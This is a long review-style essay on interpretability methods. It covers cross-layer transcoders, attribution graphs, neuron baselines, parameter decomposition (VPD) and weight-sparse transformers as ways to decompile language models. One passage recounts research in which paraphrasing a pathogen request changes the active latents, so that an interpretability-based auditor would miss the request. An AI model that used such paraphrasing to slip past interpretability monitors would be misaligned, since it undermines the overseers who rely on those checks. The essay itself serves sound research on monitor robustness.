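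A chain of transcoders, one per layer, can become repetitive if the network builds up the same property over many layers, because each layer then needs its own latent for it. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the predicted output of layer $l$ as

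$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ holds the latents that read from layer $l'$. Each pair of layers has its own decoder, and training minimises the error at all layers together.

Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 32,768 latents per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. For each token, their best version used the 360 strongest latents from the whole model, so that difficult layers could have more. It left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained on average, compared with 27.6% for a version that used exactly ten latents per layer. A version with the more common JumpReLU design left 32.2% unexplained, though it used 452 latents per token. With ten latents per layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19, where choosing latents from the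 whole model lowered it by only 1.3–1.6 percentage points.

The replacement is also much larger than what it replaces. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so its replacement needs 666 decoders. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the decoders contain about 89 billion numbers in total, roughly eleven times as many as the model itself.

### One connection

Transcoders make it simple to calculate how one latent affects another. Suppose a latent in layer 3 is active at strength 2.0 and a latent in layer 5 reads from the same token. The inner product of the first latent's decoder direction with the second one's encoder direction is 0.3. The first latent then adds

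$$2.0 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

to the second latent's input, before its activation function. If other latents contribute −0.1 and the error nodes 0.3, the total is 0.8, and the second latent fires if this exceeds its threshold. In a cross-layer transcoder, the 0.3 sums up what the first latent writes at every layer before the second one reads.

The strength of 2.0 depends on the input, but the 0.3 comes from the weights and is the same for every text, apart from a rescaling that the network applies before each layer. Sharkey wanted this kind of readable connection. A simple product like this can't describe the connection between two SAE latents with an MLP between them, because that connection also depends on the neurons' thresholds.

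The difficulty is the number of connections. With 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers, there are about 680 billion pairs in which one latent could feed another, not counting connections between tokens. Hardly any of the products will be exactly zero, and many will be interference weights like those Olah and colleagues described.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by studying one prompt at a time. If 360 latents are active on a token, at most about 65,000 pairs can interact there. The resulting attribution graph shows how the active latents led to one prediction. It is much easier to read than the full weights, but it explains only that prediction.

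### Why the local model matches exactly

The term "replacement model" refers to two different models. In the full version, transcoders replace every MLP, and each one works from the output of the earlier ones. Anthropic's full replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original model on about half of prompts. Attribution graphs use a local version, which reproduces the original model's output exactly.

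Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, describe how to build a local version for one input. They run the original network once and save the transcoders' errors, the attention patterns, and the divisors the network uses to rescale activations. They then run the transcoders with the errors added back and the other saved values held fixed. The resulting model is linear as long as the same latents stay active, so they can divide a latent's input exactly into contributions from earlier latents, error nodes and the original input.

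The exact match doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders. If their directions were random, the output would still be the same, because larger error nodes would make up the difference. The local model also can't process a new prompt until the original network has run on it and supplied the errors and attention patterns, so it can only account for a computation that the original has already done.

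Ameisen and colleagues therefore proposed two scores for how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from latent A and 25% from an error node, and A in turn gets 75% from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.75, but the replacement score is $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$. For a chain of ten steps with 10% error at each, completeness would be 0.90 and replacement 0.35.

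Zhuo and colleagues found that their better reconstruction on Qwen3-8B raised both scores above those of other cross-layer transcoders. This shows that their graphs depend less on error nodes, but neither score tests whether the model works without those nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. The paper instead measures replacement by how much the full replacement's predicted probabilities differ from the original model's and how often their top predictions agree.

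### What interventions have confirmed

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions. If the graph attributes an answer to a latent, removing that latent should change the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen used this approach to test whether language models plan ahead. They gave five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The largest model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model's graphs, latents for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they fed into latents that promote "an".

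When Hanna and Ameisen set these planning latents to zero, the models got worse at producing "an". When they raised the latents to five times their usual strength where a model had failed, it did much better. Amplifying randomly chosen latents did not produce this improvement. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" latents promote "an" directly because the two words have similar directions. When they amplified the planning latents again but stopped other latents from changing in response, the effect was much weaker. The latents that promote "a" and "an" therefore seem to be an intermediate step between the planning latents and the output.

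This is good evidence for the mechanism in the graph, because each control could have contradicted it. But the result is specific to these cases. The interventions had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", which the models prefer by default. A similar experiment on grammatical gender in Spanish was less successful. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. Earlier work at Anthropic had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

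Mazur and colleagues tested transcoder graphs in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. In ten of their experiments, annotators judged pairs of images without knowing which one came from a modified run. In one comparison, they tried to stop the model from giving an object its usual colour. Changing latents chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target latent alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of latents chosen because they fired together with the target.

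The blind judging makes the effects credible, though the search for cases was exploratory. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. Each graph explains only one latent, at one position and one step of image generation, and can take about 40 minutes to compute on a powerful GPU. The transcoders covered only 16 of the model's 57 blocks. During an intervention, only the MLP that contained the changed latent ran on its transcoder, and everything else ran on the original network. A successful intervention can therefore confirm a path through the graph, but it doesn't show that the network could run on the latents alone.

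### Attention

Transcoders replace only the MLPs, not the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes how much each token draws on every earlier one. Attribution graphs hold these amounts fixed at their original values.

Suppose the latent with strength 2.0 is active on an earlier token and reaches the second latent through an attention head. The head gives that token a weight of 0.5, and the product of the directions, after the head's transformation, is 0.3. The contribution is $2.0 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. The graph shows where the 2.0 came from, but the 0.5 is copied from the original run, so the graph can't show whether a different subject would have made the head attend to a different token. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their graphs ignore whatever determines the attention patterns, but consider them useful in practice.

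Ladner and Althoff (2026) argue in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention layers are usually interpretable because they compute a relation between tokens. But attention would still need replacing, because its patterns show which tokens a head attends to and not which latents caused it to attend to them. A decompiled network would have to compute the patterns from the latents.

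Decompilation, as Sharkey's agenda describes it, requires a way to decompose attention. The agenda mentions two early attempts at this. One used a modified attention block to separate heads with overlapping functions, and it worked in a toy model. The other addressed attention's routing directly by training sparse modules to reproduce the attention pattern.

Changing the network can make the problem smaller. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. The researchers built ten attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders and counted the attention components needed to explain 90% of the connections' strength. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than the ordinary one. In a case study, they also traced which latents caused a head to attend to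 a particular token, which is the missing part of the explanation. Having so few components may make this practical for whole graphs. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained model rather than the original. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues go further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training models in which most weights are zero so that there is less to decompile.

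### Skipped steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also produce the right output through different steps from the original network's. Suppose the original network detects A in layer 1, uses A to compute B in layer 2, and uses B to compute C in layer 3. In the training text, C always follows A. The latent for A can write to the outputs of all three layers, so it can supply both B and C directly. The transcoder then replaces the chain from A to B to C with two separate connections, one from A to B and one from A to C.

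Both versions produce the same activations on ordinary text, but removing B from the original network also removes C, while C remains in the cross-layer transcoder because it doesn't depend on B there. An auditor who trusted the transcoder would conclude that removing B is harmless, or that C needs no intermediate reasoning.

Training rewards this shortcut because a latent counts towards the sparsity limit only once, however many layers it writes to. This fits the results of Zhuo and colleagues, whose transcoder used an average of 13.8 latents in layer 3, although that layer was easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. They explain that early latents can write to later layers with little extra penalty, so the last layers' outputs come partly from latents in earlier layers. This doesn't prove that the transcoder skips real steps, since the network itself may keep adding to the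 same property over many layers.

That possibility is also the best argument for the design. If ten layers each strengthen the same signal, one latent that writes to all ten is a shorter and clearer description than ten nearly identical ones. Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders give smaller graphs than separate transcoders for each layer. But decompilation needs a correct account of the order of events, and a shorter description doesn't always give one. Separate transcoders remove the reward for writing to many layers at once, but they don't rule out the error, since a latent in layer 3 can still learn to detect A instead of B if the two always occur together.

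### Errors across layers

In a full replacement, each layer receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own error, so the network can perform poorly even if each replacement works well on its own. For example, if replacing each layer changed the top prediction on 2% of prompts, independently of the others, replacing all 36 layers would leave only 48% of predictions unchanged. Real errors aren't independent, and later layers can amplify or dampen them.

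The clearest measurements come from vision. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on CLIP, a model that can classify images by comparing them with text. CLIP divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens, much as a language model processes words. The researchers replaced the MLPs in some or all of CLIP's 12 layers with transcoders, without adding error nodes, and measured how often the model still chose the right class. They tested two versions of CLIP with different patch sizes. The table shows results for the version with larger patches, using 128 active latents per token in each layer.

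| Images | Original accuracy | Last five layers replaced, cross-layer | All layers replaced, cross-layer | All layers replaced, separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.1% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing the last five layers with transcoders did not reduce performance, but replacing all twelve reduced it by 4 to 12 percentage points. This drop was hard to predict from the scores of individual layers, because the transcoders explained about 90% of the variance on average. Cross-layer transcoders did no better than separate ones when all twelve layers were replaced.

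Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced the MLPs with transcoders for only one token, the one used to compute CLIP's output. Accuracy stayed almost the same even with all 12 layers replaced. They see this as evidence that transcoders are a reliable substitute for the MLPs' computation on that token. It is weak evidence for decompilation, because the original MLPs still processed every image patch.

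Their best full replacement is more encouraging. On the version of CLIP with smaller patches, JumpReLU transcoders reduced ImageNet-100 accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%. Transcoders that keep the latents with the largest positive or negative values reduced it to 70.8%. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents, so it may have had the advantage of using more of them. Still, the result shows that a full set of transcoders can preserve most of a network's accuracy on a task.

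Image classification is an easier test than predicting text, though. CLIP assigns each image to one of about a hundred classes, whereas a language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens at every position. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, since a replacement can match the original's accuracy while making different mistakes. All of these models also still use the original attention.

Training all the transcoders together could reduce the accumulated error. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the intact network, so the later transcoders were never trained on inputs containing the earlier ones' errors. If each were instead trained on the output of those before it, it could learn to correct those errors. But the transcoders might then reach the right output by a different computation from the original network's, as Braun and colleagues' SAEs seemed to do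 when they were trained to match only the network's output.

### Paraphrases and worst cases

Researchers normally evaluate replacements on ordinary text. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff published a critique about what happens when the input changes slightly. In their opening example, the latents most active on a request about cultivating a pathogen concern pathogens, so an auditor who relied on them would block the request. After the request is paraphrased, the most active latents concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

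They tested SAEs and transcoders on five small language models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They compared each sentence's 20 most active latents before and after a change in wording, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. A score of 1 means the sets are the same. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average score over layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, or roughly 11 to 18 shared latents. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average was between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 shared latents. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about two of the SAE's 20 latents were still in the top 20.

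These changes may not reflect a flaw in the replacement. The same paraphrases affect the language model, and a faithful replacement should change whenever the model does. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and report that GPT-2 itself changed its top prediction for 21% of the single-word substitutions. A synonym can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case different latents should fire.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing the replacement directly with the part of the network it stands for. They consider all the activations that a set of paraphrases could produce at one layer, along with every blend of them. A replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the original on this set if no entry of its output ever differs from the correct value by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the condition is

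$$\lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the set}$$

where $\text{TC}(h)$ is the transcoder's output. Testing many examples can never establish this, because there may be a worse one that nobody tried. Ladner and Althoff instead use formal verification, which calculates a limit that the error provably can't exceed. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit, and the true worst case lies between the two.

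On GPT-2, the SAE in layer 1 had a worst-case error below 1, about as much as the paraphrases changed the model's own activations. The errors grew in later layers, to a size that Ladner and Althoff consider too large for meaningful interpretation. Transcoders generally did worse than SAEs. Cautious verification can't fully explain the growth, because the errors the researchers actually found grew too. But some of the blended activations may never arise from real text, so the errors on real sentences could be smaller.

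When they fine-tuned an SAE for GPT-2 to keep the worst-case error small, the proven limit on that error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used fewer latents. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active latents could be proven to stay among the most active under paraphrasing. They attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2, which is plausible given how often its predictions changed.

The critique sets a stricter standard for decompilation than average error on ordinary text, which matters if auditors are to rely on the result. It doesn't show that decompilation is impossible. The verification method can't handle a whole language model, so there is no guarantee yet for a decompiled network. Each certificate covers one layer, and small errors at every layer could add up.

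### Testing a complete replacement

A decisive test would replace the whole network, including attention, without using error nodes or anything else from the original network's forward pass. Researchers would then compare the replacement with the original on ordinary text, on unusual inputs and under interventions.

Researchers testing the replacement on ordinary text would report its prediction loss, preferably as the amount of training compute an ordinary model would need to match it. They would also report how often the replacement and the original network give the same top prediction, and how much their probabilities differ. A smaller ordinary model with the same loss as the replacement would be a useful comparison. If it agreed with the original just as often, the replacement's agreement would show only that competent language models tend to make similar predictions.

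The unusual inputs should include text that wasn't used to train the replacement, such as other languages, long documents and adversarial prompts. The replacement should fail on these inputs where the original fails. For example, a paraphrase should have the same effect on a faithful replacement's prediction as on GPT-2's, whether or not the prediction changes. Counting matching changes avoids penalizing the replacement for the original's fragility.

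Interventions matter most because they can reveal when two networks produce the same output through different computations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that a change to the replacement should have the same effect as the corresponding change to the original. For the chain from A to B to C, researchers would remove B from both networks and check whether C disappears from both. They should choose B with a method that doesn't depend on the replacement, such as the supervised directions that separated countries from continents in GPT-2, since choosing latents from the replacement's own graph would bias the test in its favour. They should also test many randomly chosen interventions, predicting each effect from the replacement's weights before running it. If the predictions fail even though the two networks agree on ordinary text, the replacement is a different model that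 happens to give similar answers, and an auditor can't use its weights to learn how the original works.

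## Do other building blocks do better?

Calling SAEs the main building block of a description, or of a decompiled network, implies that no alternative works better. One alternative is to use the network's own neurons or weights, and another is to train a network whose parts are simple from the start. All of these are now competitive with SAEs and transcoders for at least some purposes.

### Neurons

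Transcoders exist because neurons are polysemantic, but the neurons compute an MLP's output exactly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested how much of that output remains when only a few neurons are kept per token in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

In these models each neuron takes two readouts of the MLP's input, $g$ and $u$, along directions $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The activation can be positive or negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two cases as separate units. When $g$ is large, the activation is roughly $g\,u$, and its gradient is

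$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

The gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if both readouts are 3, and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is −3 instead. Each half of a neuron therefore reads roughly one direction and writes one direction, as a transcoder latent does.

Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 such halves in each MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen most active on each token and set the rest to zero. Without any correction, the error is larger than from always guessing the mean output. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output, so that it matched both the MLP's output and the model's original predictions. They measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities are the same as the original ones and grows as they move apart. With the map, the pruned neurons had a lower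 KL divergence than transcoders but still reconstructed the MLP's output much worse. Adding a second map from the MLP's input narrowed the reconstruction gap without lowering the KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions, which fits with Braun and colleagues' results for SAEs trained on the output.

The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because their correction was fitted to the model's predictions and the open-source transcoders apparently got no such correction. The map also changes the direction that each neuron writes, so the parts are no longer exactly the network's own. But the change is small, and the neurons still give a much shorter mathematical description of an MLP. The map has 6.6 million entries per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents needs 1.3 billion numbers for the directions it reads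 and writes. Naming one of the 20,480 neuron halves also takes only about 14 bits, compared with 18 for one of the transcoder's latents.

### Neurons in disguise

Many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as a copy if the directions it reads from and writes to both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of one transcoder's latents match a neuron, but they account for 64% of all firings. In the 27-billion-parameter version, 37% of the latents match a neuron and account for 83% of firings. Matches are much rarer in early layers.

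These copies also seem to be the latents most likely to reappear when a transcoder is trained again with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder, 9,800 latents in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million latents, the number with a close match rose only to 22,000. The copies may reappear partly because they fire more than ten times as often as other latents, and latents that fire often tend to be more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that JumpReLU transcoders have many reproducible latents that don't match a neuron.

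A separate test compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. For each token, the responses form a matrix (the Jacobian), and the two matrices had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The latents that copy MLP neurons reached 0.3 by themselves, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the copies of 28 neurons that another team had linked to addition reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

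Transcoders are better than neurons at picking out specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect common two-word phrases such as "social security". For 76% of the phrases, the chosen transcoder latent was most active on text containing the phrase. The chosen neurons almost never passed this check, although a probe on the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 at detecting the phrases. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was only 22% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 3% for a plain TopK one, so the advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. When a language model judged neurons and latents by their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents, but they were harder to interpret when the examples came from their whole activation range. In one prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined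 neurons into latents that responded only to red.

Neurons also do better in circuits than earlier work suggested. Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE latents for their grammar circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the methods developed for transcoder graphs to raw neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, the resulting circuits can in some settings be as sparse and faithful as those built from learned latents. The high neuron counts in earlier work may therefore be partly due to poor estimates of each neuron's effect.

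For mathematical description, then, neurons are a strong alternative to SAE features wherever a network has them. They also have an advantage for decompilation, because the original weights already connect them. However, attribution graphs built from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google's transcoders. Neurons are worse for taking features out of superposition, because a single neuron can respond to several concepts, and they can't be used to describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among the neurons of a single layer, but they concede that they tested faithfulness only for small changes and did not study weak activations.

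### Why Sharkey turned to the weights

Sharkey moved away from SAEs soon after publishing his agenda. He co-wrote *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which proposes splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked him about the method and its relation to SAEs.

One of Sharkey's reasons was that SAE latents have relationships that the SAE doesn't explain. For example, the directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen are similar, which suggests that the latents share something more basic and aren't the fundamental units of the computation. The meta-SAE that split Einstein into German and other parts also suggests this. Sharkey's hypothesis is that these directions are similar because the network later applies the same "German" computation to all of them. If so, the way to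 understand how the directions are arranged is to study the computations. He admitted that the parts of the computation might also have a similar unexplained geometry.

Another reason was attention, which Sharkey had tried to decompose with several junior researchers. He found that adding an SAE in one place and a transcoder in another made some progress but was conceptually unsatisfying, and he wanted a single method for any architecture. He also argued that activations are only the results of a computation, while the weights carry it out, including on inputs that nobody has tested. An account of the weights might therefore support firmer claims about things like a model's mechanisms for deception.

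Filan suggested that the new method was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself. Sharkey agreed that there were many parallels, since both methods are used to find a description that uses few objects at a time.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for parts that add up to it:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C$$

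Only a few parts should be necessary on any one input, and each part should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single part. The simplest matrices have rank one, meaning they can be written as $u v^\top$. Such a matrix takes the dot product of the input with $v$ and multiplies $u$ by the result.

The triangle from the beginning shows how this works. A toy network stores three features along $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ in two dimensions, then reads each one back along its own direction with a ReLU. Each part contains the weights that store and read one feature. If features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, the network outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Part 3 has nothing to store, and the ReLU turns its readout of −1 into 0, so we can remove part 3 completely without changing the output. The two remaining parts still output 0.5 instead of 1 for each active feature.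 They should reproduce this error because their purpose is to describe what the network computes.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's parameters into parts. Each training step runs the network with all the parts and uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the $k$ most important parts and adjusts them to match the original output. The experiments used toy models, including one that stores features in superposition and one that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

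APD is computationally demanding because every part is as large as the network. For a network with 67 million weights, 10,000 parts would contain 670 billion numbers. Sharkey also told Filan that the method is sensitive to its settings and that he was not fully happy with using rank to measure simplicity.

Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), reduces the computing resources needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one parts. A rank-one part of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 2.4 million. A second neural network predicts how important each part is on each token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). During training, SPD weakens the unnecessary parts by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same.

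Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced some of this random weakening with an adversary. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. If part $c$ of a matrix has importance $g_c$, the altered matrix is

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

Here $\Delta$ contains the weights that the parts do not capture. The value of $m_c$ must stay at 1 for an essential part but can be anything between 0 and 1 for an unnecessary one. The adversary searches for the combination of values that changes the network's output most, and training adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce that change. VPD still uses random combinations too. Its other penalties keep the total importance low, discourage parts that are important on many inputs, and keep $\Delta$ small.

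The unnecessary parts must be removable in any combination, not only all at once. Suppose part A raises an output by 1 and part B lowers it by 1. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so neither is unnecessary. The stricter rule also excludes a version of Jenner's useless dictionary that has a separate part for every input. If each part reproduced the right answer on its own input, removing all the others would give perfect results. But the adversary may choose to leave the others on, and they then interfere with the answer.

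### How much a few parts can reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. Training used only about 10,000 of these, and on average 205 were important on each token.

This description is short compared with those from the methods discussed so far. The parts in use require between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, while the weights they replace contain about 28 million. Specifying which parts are important takes about 1,400 bits per token for the whole network. The cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, by contrast, were much larger than the model.

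Accuracy is less impressive. The table compares the loss of several versions with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training.

| Version of the network | Prediction loss | Share of training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts marked as important | 2.94 | 12% |

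The version that reaches 82% would pass the 75% threshold in Greenblatt's bet, but it uses every part on every token. The short description, which uses only the important parts, reaches 12%. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, where an SAE replaced only one layer's activations, but the two models differ too much in size and training for the comparison to mean much.

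### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs at once, using either VPD's parts or transcoders. At the same sparsity, VPD increased the prediction loss less than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did. This held whether the researchers measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But VPD was trained to preserve the network's output, while these transcoders were trained to reconstruct activations. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

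They therefore trained new transcoders to preserve the output. Some were trained on the original network's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss increased for per-layer transcoders under each kind of test. The increase was smallest when the training matched the test.

| Replacement | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
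|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders receive the kind of input they were trained on. The right-hand column is the relevant one for decompilation, because a network that runs by itself has no access to the original activations. In that column, the best transcoders do at least as well as VPD. However, the same transcoders do badly when they receive correct inputs. They seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of learning what each MLP does. An auditor who studied one of them separately would be misled about the MLP it replaces.

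VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Training always used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, by a stricter count than the one above, even as the number available varied from half to four times the usual number. Transcoders used nearly all their latents. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large, while the equivalent figure for VPD was 2.7%.

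The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because VPD's parts often have no close match in another run. Across random seeds, the directions they read and write had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest counterparts. Transcoders trained on the output scored slightly lower, but ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. VPD therefore finds a stable number of parts, but not the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, as others have argued in defence of SAEs.

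### Attention

VPD's clearest advantage is that it applies to attention in the same way as to MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from an earlier one. VPD splits the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so the score for each pair of tokens becomes a sum over pairs of parts. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, one pair contributes

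$$(v_Q \cdot x_{\text{now}})\,(u_Q \cdot u_K)\,(v_K \cdot x_{\text{earlier}})$$

For example, one query part in the model responds to forms of "to be", and one key part responds to "it". If the query part reads 2 from "is", the key part reads 3 from "it", and the directions they write have an inner product of 0.1, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 to the score. If the earlier word isn't "it", the key part reads close to zero and the pair adds almost nothing. Ordinary attribution graphs leave out this dependence.

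The parts also span multiple heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. Analyzing each head as a unit would have revealed several similar heads but not the mechanism they share.

VPD brings decompilation closer but does not complete it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the output from a graph alone. The sparse version also depends on the original network, because the predictor that selects the important parts uses the original activations at every layer. The predictor also has access to later tokens, which the language model does not. Its input and output layers alone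 have about 136 million weights, twice as many as the model it helps to explain.

### Adversaries and scale

VPD's parts withstand a weak adversary, but a stronger one can find combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that change the output completely. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320.

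This matters because the strict rule lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the network's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text. Both sets together should still give the right output on both texts, but they may not if the parts interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness this requires. They argue that complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from many inactive parts to change the output. A practical standard would cover the combinations someone is likely to try when studying or editing the model.

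Nobody has shown that VPD works on a large model. SAEs and transcoders already exist for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 400 times as many parameters as the model in this experiment. VPD also has several settings that need tuning for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is.

Even so, VPD currently looks better than SAEs for mathematical description, at least in small models, because its parts add up to the network's own weights and take up little more space than those weights. It is also more promising for decompilation, since it covers attention. The case for using it to take features out of superposition is weaker. Parameter decomposition can separate overlapping features in the toy models, but the low agreement between seeds makes it hard to say which parts of a language model are the real ones.

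In the description of his research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Sharkey presents parameter decomposition as a response to the problems of SAEs and related methods. But he isn't confident that either approach minimises the length of the right type of description. He suspects that curved surfaces along which a computation varies, which he calls computational manifolds, could describe networks more concisely than SAE latents or VPD's parts.

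### Networks trained to be sparse

Developers could train a network to be easier to interpret instead of analyzing an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The Sparse Transformer discussed earlier instead limits how many neurons are active.

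For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They could also make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

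*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. The zero weights need no explanation, so a large share of the whole network can be interpreted.

A network with most of its weights fixed at zero can compute less than a dense network of the same size, so it has to be larger to predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports only that its weight-sparse models retain "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold figure doesn't measure how much capability they lose, because it compares models that predict text about equally well.

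For decompilation, a weight-sparse network has an advantage over any replacement model because it runs by itself, including its attention. It has no reconstruction error, since the readable network itself produces the output. It also reduces the need to take features out of superposition, because sparse weights make the residual stream activations sparser. But it can't be used to describe an existing model.

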